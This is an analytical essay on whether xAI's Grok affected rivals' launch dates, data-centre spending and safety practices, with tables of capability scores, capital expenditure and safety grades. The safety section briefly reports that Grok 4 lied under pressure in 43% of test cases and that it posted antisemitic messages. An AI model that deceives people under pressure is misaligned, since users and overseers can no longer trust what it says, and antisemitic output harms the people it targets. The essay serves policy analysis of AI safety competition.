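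This calculation assumes that releases happen at random times but at a constant average rate. But companies may avoid holidays or time launches for their own conferences, and OpenAI and Anthropic both released major models on 5 February 2026. When releases bunch together, more periods contain none. New ECI leaders, though, have appeared a little more regularly than the formula assumes. The shortest lead lasted 16 days, so no 14-day period contained two changes. Counting the actual dates gives a chance of about 27% instead of 24%, so the assumption makes little difference here.

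Chance less easily explains why a rival released a model the day after each of Grok 4.1, Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, the last of which xAI launched on 12 August 2026. The three rivals launched something on about one day in thirteen, and xAI made about ten Grok releases over the period, so fewer than one next-day release would be expected by chance. The pattern deserves some caution because it only became apparent after looking at the dates. If it is more than luck, the most likely explanation is that xAI timed its launches to come just before rival launches it expected, because a company can hardly prepare a major model launch overnight.

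Rivals might also have hurried because of a version of Grok that had not yet been released. In November 2025 Musk said Grok 5 would arrive in the first three months of 2026 and be the smartest AI in the world by a significant margin, according to *Glömda frågan vid hajpen*, from the Swedish news service Omni. A rival that believed him had good reason to launch before the new year or soon after it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made seven launches between January and March 2026, or one every 12.9 days, which was close to their usual pace. Grok 5 did not arrive in those months, and the three companies may not have expected it to.

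### How near Grok came to the front

A developer has more reason to hurry if the next Grok might beat its own best model. No Grok model appears among Epoch AI's record-setters, but Grok's distance behind the leader has varied widely. The last column of the next table shows how long before each Grok's release a rival had first released a higher-scoring model.

| Model | Released | ECI | Leader's ECI at the time | Months behind |
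|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2, updated version | December 2024 | 130.8 | 136.6 (o1-mini) | 3 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 139.1 | 142.7 (o1) | 2 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 146.9 | 147.5 (o3-pro) | 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | February 2026 | 152.1 | 156.2 (GPT-5.3 Codex) | 3 |
| Grok 4.3 Beta | April 2026 | 149.2 | 158.6 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 8 |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 153.9 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 7 |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 156.2 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 6 |

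The table dates Grok 3 to its launch in February 2025, although Epoch AI dates it to April. By April, Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the gap had grown from 3.6 points to 5.6.

Grok 4 came closest, scoring 0.6 points below OpenAI's o3-pro. That difference is too small to say with any confidence which model was better, because Epoch AI gives Grok 4 a 90% range of 145.3 to 148.5, and the range for o3-pro overlaps most of it.

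If Grok ever hastened a major launch, the best candidate is GPT-5. OpenAI released it 29 days after Grok 4, and it took the lead with a score of 150. The only evidence that Grok 4 hastened the release is that timing and the closeness of the two models' scores. OpenAI could not have trained GPT-5 in 29 days, so Grok 4 could have affected only the final preparations. OpenAI had also set its previous record in June and set its next in October, so a release in early August fits its own pace.

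One weakness of the ECI as a guide to what worried rivals is that Epoch AI calculates the scores with hindsight and revises them as it adds benchmarks, whereas managers had to decide with the results available at the time. Grok could look better in those results than in the ECI. Grok 3 topped Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers without knowing which models wrote them, with a score of about 1,400. VentureBeat also quoted Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher with early access, who judged Grok 3's reasoning to be around the state of the art and found that it solved a problem that DeepSeek-R1 and Claude had failed to solve.

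In July 2025 xAI claimed that Grok 4 had the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. A rival executive who read the news on either launch day would have had reason to worry, even though neither model set an ECI record.

By June 2026, those grounds had weakened. Omni reported that Grok 4 had fallen behind models from more than ten competitors, several of them Chinese, and that xAI had delayed Grok 5 several times. When Grok 4.5 came out the next month, even xAI did not claim that it beat the largest and latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

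How close Grok 4.6 came to rival models depends on the measure. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks. That put it level with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, and one point behind Claude Fable 5. On the ECI it was almost five points behind Sol and more than six behind Fable 5, or about five months' progress at the recent rate. The ECI draws on more than 50 benchmarks, so it is harder for a developer to score well on it by being strong in a few areas. xAI followed with Grok 4.7 on 21 September 2026.

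### When rivals did change their plans

OpenAI's reactions to three other competitors provide a useful comparison, because each left better evidence than closeness in time.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and within a week its app was the most popular free one on Apple's App Store. The following Monday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised what R1 delivered for its price in a post on X and added, "we will pull up some releases," according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. This was a public statement that OpenAI would bring some launches forward, made by the person with authority over their dates. Altman did not name the releases or say how much earlier they would come. OpenAI launched o3-mini four days later and GPT-4.5 at the end of February, but his post doesn't show when either would have appeared otherwise. He also had reason to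 sound energetic, because people were asking that week whether OpenAI had lost its advantage.

Grok 3 appeared four weeks after R1 and was almost equally capable, with ECI scores of 139.1 and 139.7. If capability alone determined how rivals responded, Grok 3 should have drawn much the same response as R1. But Altman had made his promise three weeks before Grok 3 appeared, so OpenAI may already have been moving as fast as it could.

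But the two models also threatened OpenAI in different ways. R1's free app competed directly for ChatGPT's users, and its low cost put pressure on OpenAI's prices. xAI first sold Grok 3 mainly to subscribers, at $30 or $40 a month, so most people would never try it. OpenAI could reasonably have worried more about R1, even if Grok 3 was equally good.

Gemini 3 threatened OpenAI on both counts. It scored almost three points higher on the ECI than OpenAI's best model, and Google put it into products with billions of users on the first day. On 1 December 2025, two weeks after the launch, Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red". Fortune (2025), citing The Information, reported that he called it "a critical time for ChatGPT" and postponed other projects, including advertising. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed the memo through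 its own sources and added that OpenAI would also delay work on AI agents.

The memo is strong evidence that competition changed OpenAI's priorities, but the effect on release dates is less clear. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo and regained the ECI lead with the Pro version. But Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denied that the model was a direct result of the code red (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*).

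Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told a conference that many businesses use such alerts to sharpen their focus. He also said the aim was to improve faster and promised "a really exciting series" of releases soon, according to Fortune (2025).

Both executives had an interest in playing down panic. Simo's denial is still plausible, since ten days is far too short to build a model. Ten days may be enough to move a launch date, though, and her carefully worded denial of a "direct result" doesn't rule that out. The code red delayed other products, so OpenAI responded to pressure from Google by slowing part of its work to speed up the rest.

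The third case is ChatGPT. Roose (2023), in *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, reported that an OpenAI executive told staff in mid-November 2022 to release a chatbot within two weeks. The order confused some of them, because they had spent the year working towards GPT-4. Press accounts have attributed the hurry to a fear that Anthropic would release a chatbot first. The order is more certain than the motive, because staff can describe a sudden change of plan more easily than the reasons behind it.

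If fear of Anthropic did prompt the order, then a company can change a rival's launch date before releasing anything itself, since Anthropic did not launch Claude until March 2023, four months later. xAI could in principle have had the same effect in the summer of 2023, when Musk had announced the company but not a product. Rivals had reason to take it seriously because its founding team included experienced researchers from DeepMind, Google and OpenAI.

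All three cases concern OpenAI, whose staff and executives have been unusually ready to talk, and the cases are little evidence of how Google or Anthropic make such decisions. They do make OpenAI's silence about Grok somewhat more informative, because Altman was willing to name a competitor as a reason to move faster, and reporters learned of his code red within a day. If OpenAI had reorganised its work because of Grok, that would probably have become public too. But a decision to launch a finished model one week earlier could easily have stayed private.

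Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI could have revealed a decision to release a model sooner because of Grok, but no message showing OpenAI's leaders making one has become widely known from the case. The most useful documents would be OpenAI's launch schedules for GPT-5 from before and after 9 July 2025, when Grok 4 appeared. If OpenAI chose an earlier launch date in the days that followed, and its messages from that week gave Grok as the reason, these records would establish an effect that the public release dates cannot.

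## Whether rivals spent more on computing because of xAI

Data centres take a long time to build, so any effect xAI had on rivals' spending would have appeared later, and lasted longer, than any effect on their launch dates. xAI might have raised rivals' spending by spending so much itself that they felt they had to match it. It might have shown them how to build faster, which would have brought their spending forward. Or it might have bought chips they wanted, raising their costs while leaving them with less computing.

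### How xAI built Colossus

The Greater Memphis Chamber announced xAI's plan for Colossus in June 2024. xAI says it built the first stage, with 100,000 Nvidia chips, in 122 days and doubled the number of chips in another 92. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the pace superhuman and said such a project normally takes about three years to plan and another year to get working. Huang had reason to be generous, since Nvidia had sold xAI the chips, but most of xAI's rivals were also Nvidia customers and would have heard the remark.

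xAI saved much of the time by using a former Electrolux factory, which spared it from putting up a building. It saved more by making its own electricity. The site needed 150 megawatts at peak, and while xAI was still negotiating its supply with the city, it brought in 14 portable gas generators from a company called VoltaGrid. The New Yorker reported in May 2025 that volunteers with a thermal camera had found at least 33 generators giving off heat. Environmental groups said that xAI was running them illegally, and the county health department granted a permit only that July.

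xAI relied on gas again at its second site, Colossus 2. Reuters reported in July 2026 that the company had installed 59 gas turbines there without federal air permits, three months after the NAACP and other civil rights groups sued over the site. A rival that wanted to copy the whole method would therefore have had to accept lawsuits and angry neighbours too.

The industry measures data centres by their electricity use, because power limits how many chips a site can run. Colossus 1 now has more than 220,000 chips and uses over 300 megawatts. Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts in September 2026 and ranked it the largest AI data centre in operation. SpaceX's total computing capacity reached 1,700 megawatts at the end of that month, up from 600 a year earlier, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3*.

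### xAI's share of the spending

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spend the most on data centres. By the Financial Times' count, their combined capital expenditure was about $410 billion in 2025, and after their first-quarter results they planned about $725 billion for 2026.

xAI's $12.7 billion in 2025 was 61% of SpaceX's capital expenditure, Tunguz notes, but only about a sixth of what he gives for Microsoft or Amazon alone. It then rose steeply. Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026) reports $15.8 billion for the second quarter of 2026, about 21 times as much as a year earlier. For the third quarter, EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) gives $16.4 billion.

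SpaceX's third-quarter results did not include a full-year forecast, but analysts expect the whole company's capital expenditure to be about $70 billion in 2026, according to Gerut. AI accounted for 86% of capital expenditure in the second quarter, as Space Daily's *SpaceX spent $15.8 billion building AI compute infrastructure in just three months* (2026) reports, and for about 84% in the third. If AI accounts for 85% over the year, xAI will spend about $60 billion.

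| Capital expenditure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | $410 billion | $725 billion (planned) |
| xAI | $12.7 billion | about $60 billion (estimated) |
| xAI's share of the five companies' total | 3% | 8% |

The table probably understates xAI's share of AI spending, because the four larger companies' spending also covers equipment for ordinary cloud computing and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. Even so, xAI's spending in 2025 was too small to have forced the others to match it. The four companies planned to spend $315 billion more in 2026 than in 2025. To have caused even a tenth of that increase, xAI would have had to prompt about $2.50 of extra spending by them for every dollar it spent in 2025.

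The dates also don't fit well with the idea that xAI drove this spending. The four companies had announced most of their plans for 2026 before SpaceX published its second-quarter AI spending, which made the surge clear. Rivals could see the construction in Memphis, and Musk was open about his ambitions, but they had not yet seen xAI spend on anything like this scale.

OpenAI's plans are also much larger than xAI's. Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. Early in 2026 the company gave investors a lower figure of about $600 billion by 2030, which is still around $120 billion a year. Suppliers such as Oracle and Microsoft do most of the building, and OpenAI pays them over time, so adding these sums to the table would count some data centres twice.

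xAI looks larger beside Anthropic, which spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. xAI's capital expenditure was nearly twice that in the second quarter alone. The two figures measure different things, since Anthropic mostly pays for the use of other companies' machines and xAI buys machines that last for years. Still, a developer without a data centre business of its own had more reason than Google or Microsoft to find xAI's spending alarming.

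### Whether rivals copied the speed

A fast builder can raise its rivals' annual spending without spending much itself. Suppose a company plans to spend $30 billion on a group of data centres over three years. If it learns from a competitor how to finish in eighteen months, its annual spending doubles from $10 billion to $20 billion. The total cost of the data centres stays the same.

Some evidence suggests that xAI's speed worried OpenAI. In September 2024, soon after Musk announced that Colossus was running, The Information reported that Altman had told Microsoft executives he was concerned that xAI would soon have more computing power than OpenAI. The sources were anonymous, but they described a private conversation. Still, Altman wanted more capacity from Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's servers, and a fast-moving rival helped him make the case. A month later, The Information reported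 that OpenAI, which thought Microsoft was too slow, was turning to other suppliers.

However, OpenAI was considering huge computing projects before Colossus. In March 2024, three months before xAI's Memphis announcement, The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a $100 billion supercomputer called Stargate. OpenAI reused the name in January 2025 for a $500 billion programme with other partners. Altman's reported worry may explain some of his impatience with Microsoft, but it can't explain why OpenAI wanted so much computing in the first place.

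Wired reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had hired Uday Ruddarraju and Mike Dalton, two infrastructure engineers who had worked on xAI's Colossus data centre. That September xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it was hiring xAI's staff to obtain trade secrets, including xAI's methods for building data centres quickly. OpenAI denied this, and in February 2026 a judge dismissed the first version of the complaint. Engineers can take general know-how to a new employer without taking trade secrets, so xAI's methods could have spread to OpenAI even if the accusation was wrong.

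The claim that Meta copied xAI comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips and data centres. In July 2025 it reported that Meta was installing computers in tent-like structures, with prefabricated power and cooling equipment and no backup generators, and that xAI's speed had inspired the design. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, confirmed the same month that the company was using tents to save the years needed for a conventional building, but he described them as a method that Meta had pioneered.

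Zuckerberg would have been unlikely to credit Musk in public, so his account doesn't rule out imitation. But SemiAnalysis did not quote anyone at Meta who named xAI as the example it followed. Meta also had its own reason to hurry, because its Llama 4 models had disappointed developers that April. xAI had used an old factory, not tents, so Meta could have learned from it mainly that a company could save time by giving up some comfort and reliability.

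Gas power has spread as well. In October 2025 VoltaGrid announced that it would supply 2.3 gigawatts of gas generation to Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI. VoltaGrid had already supplied Colossus, so Oracle very probably knew of xAI's example. But a builder facing a wait of several years for a grid connection would very likely think of generating its own power anyway.

Politicians and regulators have added to that pressure. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the federal energy regulator ordered all six grid operators it regulates to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres. Anthropic had promised in February to bring new power generation online, as part of a pledge to cover certain electricity costs. A company might therefore build a power plant to calm a dispute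 about electricity bills rather than to catch up with Musk.

xAI's example probably saved rivals some time. xAI showed publicly that a developer could build a very large site in months, and some of the people who had done it joined OpenAI. But nobody has published an estimate of how much time this saved, and each company that built faster had other reasons to do so.

### Chips, power and staff

Until chipmakers can expand production, xAI's purchases may make other buyers wait longer for chips. Musk's own companies provide a small example. In December 2023, he had Nvidia send X 12,000 chips intended for Tesla, his car company, and Tesla received chips from X's later orders in exchange. This delayed Tesla's chips but did not change the total supply.

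A newcomer can also raise rivals' spending while reducing the amount of computing they get. Suppose, with invented numbers, that chipmakers can supply 1,000 units of computing this year, and that the established developers would have bought them all at $1 million each, for $1 billion. A newcomer buys 80 units, and its demand raises the price by 10%. The established developers now pay $1.012 billion for the remaining 920 units, so they spend 1.2% more for 8% less computing than they would have had.

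Such shortages existed in 2026. Space Daily reports that supplies of chips and memory were beginning to limit SpaceX's own building, and that Musk was warning of global chip production growing too slowly. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

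xAI's chip purchases affect some rivals more than others. Google and Amazon design their own chips, and Anthropic uses both companies' chips along with Nvidia's and AMD's. xAI's orders compete most directly with those of other Nvidia customers. They also affect rivals that use other chips, though less directly, because most advanced AI chips need the same kinds of memory and come from the same few factories.

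xAI's orders probably did little to enlarge the world's supply of chips in the longer run. It was responsible for only a few per cent of the spending, and chipmakers would have had every reason to expand without it.

xAI took little electricity from rivals, because power used in Memphis would not otherwise have gone to a data centre in Texas. But manufacturers can ship gas turbines anywhere, so buyers who order later may wait longer.

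xAI also hired researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but it did not keep many of its most senior ones. All eleven of the researchers who founded the company with Musk had left by the end of March 2026. One of them, Kyle Kosic, had come from OpenAI and went back there in 2024. An extra employer can bid up pay while it is recruiting, but the most extravagant offers on record came from Meta, which Altman accused in June 2025 of offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. xAI's effect on rivals' staffing was therefore probably modest, and part of it has already reversed.

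### How xAI came to supply Anthropic

In early May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which came to more than 300 megawatts (Verdict, 2026). Two weeks later SpaceX disclosed in the prospectus for its share sale that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower fees in May and June 2026 while the capacity became available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the total at nearly $45 billion over three years. By then the agreements also covered part of Colossus 2, according to a passage of the prospectus quoted by Willison (2026).

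The two companies kept enlarging the arrangement until October. In the prospectus for its own share sale, filed on 26 October, Anthropic disclosed that it could pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). The monthly payment is due to reach about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That would be about $9.3 billion a quarter, compared with the $5.6 billion Anthropic spent on computing from all its suppliers in the second quarter.

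Anthropic used Colossus 1 because it had more demand from customers than it could serve. It warns investors that failing to secure enough computing would threaten its ability to train and offer its models. Colossus 1 was already running, so Anthropic could begin using it that month. A new data centre would have taken much longer, and Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic normally buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead.

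SpaceX presents the lease as a way to earn money from its computing while still developing its own models. According to the passage Willison quotes, it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 while renting out selected capacity there. A less flattering explanation is that xAI had built far more computing than Grok's paying customers could justify. Grok and X brought in little revenue, and renting the older site to a competitor with too many customers let xAI earn income from an expensive surplus.

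That income grew quickly. *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* (Business Today, 2026) reports that one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. That was about $5 billion, or two-thirds of the AI segment's revenue. At the planned rate of $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic's rent, before deducting running costs, would cover more than half of xAI's capital expenditure at its third-quarter pace, so Anthropic would be helping to pay for its competitor's next data centres.

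Financial Express' *SpaceX's AI boom pays off* (2026) lists Alphabet and Reflection AI, an American start-up that develops models for anyone to download, as SpaceX tenants alongside Anthropic. Google reportedly pays about $920 million a month, but it can't have paid that much throughout the third quarter, because three such payments would total $2.76 billion and the AI segment had only about $2.5 billion of revenue left after Anthropic's share. That remainder also had to include X's advertising, Grok subscriptions and sales of Cursor, so Reflection's payments must have been small beside Anthropic's. But even a modest lease could matter a good deal to a start-up that could not otherwise get enough chips to train a large model.

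The lease could speed up Anthropic's research even if Anthropic used the rented chips only to serve customers. Anthropic treats its computing as a single pool, so moving customers' requests to a chip in Memphis frees a chip elsewhere to train the next model. Tom's Hardware estimated that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion of its $8.9 billion computing bill on training, research and internal use, and $2.4 billion on serving paying customers. Anthropic was therefore likely to put much of any extra capacity into developing more powerful models.

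It is harder to say how much faster Anthropic moved than it would have without xAI. If Musk had never founded the company, Nvidia would have sold the chips to someone else, and Anthropic might have rented some of them from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The lease speeds Anthropic up to the extent that xAI got the chips working sooner than another buyer would have, or was more willing to rent them out. Both seem likely, because xAI built unusually fast, and Google and Microsoft needed much of their computing for their own products. The effect was probably strongest in 2026, when Anthropic was short of capacity and Colossus 1 was ready to use.

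Measured by maximum contract value, SpaceX is now one of Anthropic's largest suppliers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives commitments of $111 billion to Google Cloud and $110 billion to Amazon's cloud business, both slightly less than the $120.5 billion maximum for SpaceX. But Anthropic must pay most of what it has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft even if it doesn't use the capacity. Its SpaceX contracts are binding only until January and March 2027, after which either company can end them with 90 days' notice. If either company gave notice as early as possible, the contracts would end in late April and late June, and Anthropic would pay at most about $22 billion from December 2026 onwards.

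According to an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts, which circulated on X in November, the arrangement would end by the middle of 2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back, but that he expected the opposite. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also preparing an alternative, its own data centres, with partners who find the land and power. xAI could therefore speed Anthropic up considerably, but only for a short time.

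### Other reasons to build

Rivals had strong reasons to spend more on computing that had nothing to do with Musk. Anthropic is the clearest example. Its revenue rose fourteenfold, from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, while its spending on computing and infrastructure rose less than fourfold, from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion. A company whose sales grow that quickly would need many more chips even if it had no competitors.

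Customer demand explains less of the spending in 2025. In the first half of that year Anthropic spent at least $1.2 billion on training, research and internal use, slightly more than its revenue. It was betting that better models would bring in customers later. Developers had held that belief for years. In January 2020 OpenAI researchers published evidence that language models improve predictably with size, training data and computing.

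Anthropic's spending on computing has paid off so far. It earned $2.08 for every dollar of computing in the second quarter of 2026, up from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025. Results like these encourage other developers and their investors to spend more, and have probably done more to sustain the building boom than anything at xAI, whose models earned comparatively little.

It is less certain that demand will keep pace with what the companies are building. EconoTimes reports that the analyst Craig Moffett thinks SpaceX needs customers outside the technology industry to justify its investment. When developers rent computing from one another, one company's spending becomes another's revenue, and both can rise without new customers outside the industry. Anthropic's rent makes SpaceX's AI business look successful, which may help SpaceX borrow and build more. Gerut cites analysts who expect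 SpaceX's capital expenditure to reach $197 billion in 2028. If it does, xAI could affect rivals' costs much more than it did in its first three years.

Some of the boom reflects a fear of falling behind, but that fear predates xAI's large data centres. In July 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the risk of investing too little in AI was far greater than the risk of investing too much. xAI had started up its first machines in Memphis only that month, and Google was already competing with OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta.

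## Whether rivals cut safety work because of xAI

If xAI did put pressure on its rivals, safety work would have been one of the easiest things for them to cut. A developer that cannot get more chips can still save weeks by testing a finished model less. It needs nobody's permission to do so, and such cuts are among the hardest for outsiders to detect.

### How one careless developer could loosen the others

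Safety work loses a developer customers because tests delay launches and safeguards that block dangerous requests also block some harmless ones. Suppose a company thinks an extra month of tests is worth $100 million (these numbers are invented). The delay costs $50 million if no rival sells a comparable model, because most customers will wait, but $200 million if one does, because some customers leave for good. The company would therefore run the tests only if it had no such rival. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes the general fear as a race to the bottom, in which models develop faster than safeguards and safety budgets.

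A careless rival can also make caution less useful. Suppose a developer's safeguards block 90 of the 100 people who try to get its model's help with a weapon. If 60 of those 90 then get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, the safeguards have stopped only 30 people. Even a company that cared only about public safety might then wonder whether the safeguards were worthwhile. This reasoning relies on what developers call marginal risk, the danger their own model adds to that already created by other companies' models.

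xAI's bad example may instead make rivals more cautious. A company that sells to banks and hospitals can win business by offering models that are unlike Grok, and a scandal at one developer may lead to laws that bind all developers.

### What the safety frameworks allow

A safety framework is a published document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it then applies. Some frameworks contain a competitor clause, which lets the developer relax its requirements in response to a rival's actions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have explicit clauses. Anthropic makes some of its promises depend on its competitors, and Meta's definition of danger has a similar effect.

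| Framework | What a rival would have to do | What the developer could then do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Lower its own safeguards against that danger, under several conditions |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Come close behind Anthropic, or have weak safety measures | Go ahead without meeting the standard it recommends for the whole industry |
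| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Fail to adopt similar protections | Not apply some of the protections it recommends |
| Meta, February 2025 | Already offer a tool that makes the same attack possible | Treat its own model as adding no new danger |

OpenAI's clause attracted the most criticism. OpenAI announced that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements", and Fortune (2025) reported objections to that line. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is stricter than the announcement's first sentence suggests. To relax its own rules, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly admit that it is making the change, and stay more careful than the rival.

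An internal committee advises OpenAI's leaders on whether a model's safeguards are good enough to launch it. A less noticed passage of the framework, which may matter more than the clause, instructs the committee to consider, in its ordinary decisions, the risk that other companies' models already create. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major launches but may summarise or redact it. Grok could therefore have influenced a decision about safeguards without OpenAI using the clause or telling the public.

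Anthropic's change was larger. It had promised not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in the February 2026 version of its policy. The July update of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

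Three commitments in the policy's appendix depend on competitors. Under the mildest, if a rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at the same cost or less, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay. The other two concern "highly capable" models, which can replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. If every competitor at that level can make a strong case for safety, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions.

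Another competitor affects the two promises about highly capable models differently. The promise to delay depends on the nearest competitor, so a company several months behind the others, as xAI has usually been, doesn't affect it. The promise to match other developers depends on the least careful of them. If each of four competitors independently has an 80% chance of being careful enough, the chance that all four are is 41%, and adding a fifth with the same odds lowers it to 33%. A fifth with a poor safety record would lower it further, but only if that company were close to building such a model itself.

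Anthropic's stated reason for the change was competition, but not with xAI in particular. The company argued that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, mentions another reason. Under the old rules, admitting that a model had become dangerous could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit it. That problem would exist even if Anthropic had no competitors.

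The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* describes xAI, OpenAI and Google as among the rivals putting pressure on Anthropic. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's clause names a rival.

The revision could also have weakened other companies' promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on and made future coordination between developers harder. If the developer with the best reputation for safety will not bind itself, the others have less reason to. That pressure comes from Anthropic rather than from the least careful developer.

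### Whether anyone has used the clauses

No developer appears to have invoked a competitor clause, against xAI or anyone else. OpenAI's silence is some evidence that it hasn't, because it promised to acknowledge any such step publicly. OpenAI would also have had trouble confirming how good xAI's safeguards were. Developers share some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Felstead lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members, but not xAI.

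Anthropic fears a situation in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue. Its July 2026 policy says that this "has not yet arisen", but it cannot arise until somebody pauses, however bad a competitor's safeguards are. The statement therefore offers only limited reassurance about xAI.

Anthropic activated some part of the policy in November 2026, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. The Financial Times linked the news to advances in Anthropic's own AI in its headline. Activating a safety policy would normally mean tightening the rules, so this doesn't look like Anthropic lowering its standards to match Grok.

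The dates of the clauses also count against blaming xAI. Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023 before xAI had released a model, already let the company loosen its restrictions in an emergency if a reckless actor was racing ahead. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the exception to cover any developer about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind and Meta published their February 2025 frameworks about two weeks before Grok 3 appeared.

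OpenAI added its clause two months after Grok 3's release, so it could have been thinking of Grok. It is at least as likely that it was thinking of DeepSeek, whose R1 model had alarmed OpenAI that January. Anyone could download R1 and remove its safeguards.

### What xAI's own record told its rivals

xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. The launch came a day after the version of Grok on X had posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler, for which xAI apologised. Dan Hendrycks, an outside adviser to the company, said that it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but xAI had not published the results.

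xAI published a model card for Grok 4 on 20 August, six weeks after the launch, along with the final version of its risk framework. It had issued a draft of the framework in February and missed its own May deadline for completing it. The framework's limits were loose. On a test of whether a model lies under pressure, xAI would accept a model that lied in just under half of the cases, and Grok 4 lied in 43%. xAI later published cards for other versions, including Grok 4.1.

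These events showed rivals that a developer could launch a model close to the frontier without publishing test results and suffer little for it. Investors put another $20 billion into xAI six months later. In February 2026 an anonymous former employee, who may have had grievances, told The Verge that safety work at the company was effectively dead.

The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter, grades AI developers in its AI Safety Index. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces the summer 2025 scores for existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The table shows those scores beside the overall grades from three editions of the index.

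| Developer | Overall, December 2024 | Overall, July 2025 | Overall, December 2025 | Existential safety, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | D (1.0) |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | F (0.67) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | D- (0.77) |
| Meta | F | D | D | F (0.33) |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F (0.23) |

xAI is near the bottom, but so is Meta, and nobody got a good grade for existential safety. More usefully here, the grades of OpenAI and Google DeepMind rose over the year in which Grok came closest to the front. A race to the bottom should have pulled them down. The institute changed its questions between editions, so a rise of half a grade may mean little, and the index mostly rewards what companies publish. A company could improve its grade while testing its models for fewer days.

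### The shortcuts that came before Grok 4

There is good evidence that OpenAI shortened its safety tests, but it started doing so before Grok was much of a threat. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had fit the tests for its GPT-4o model into about a week that May. xAI had not yet claimed to beat the leading models. OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests that Google was the more obvious rival.

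In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers were getting only days to examine OpenAI's new models, compared with months for GPT-4. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's new framework, with its competitor clause, came shortly after such reports. OpenAI had therefore shortened its tests before it published a rule for relaxing them.

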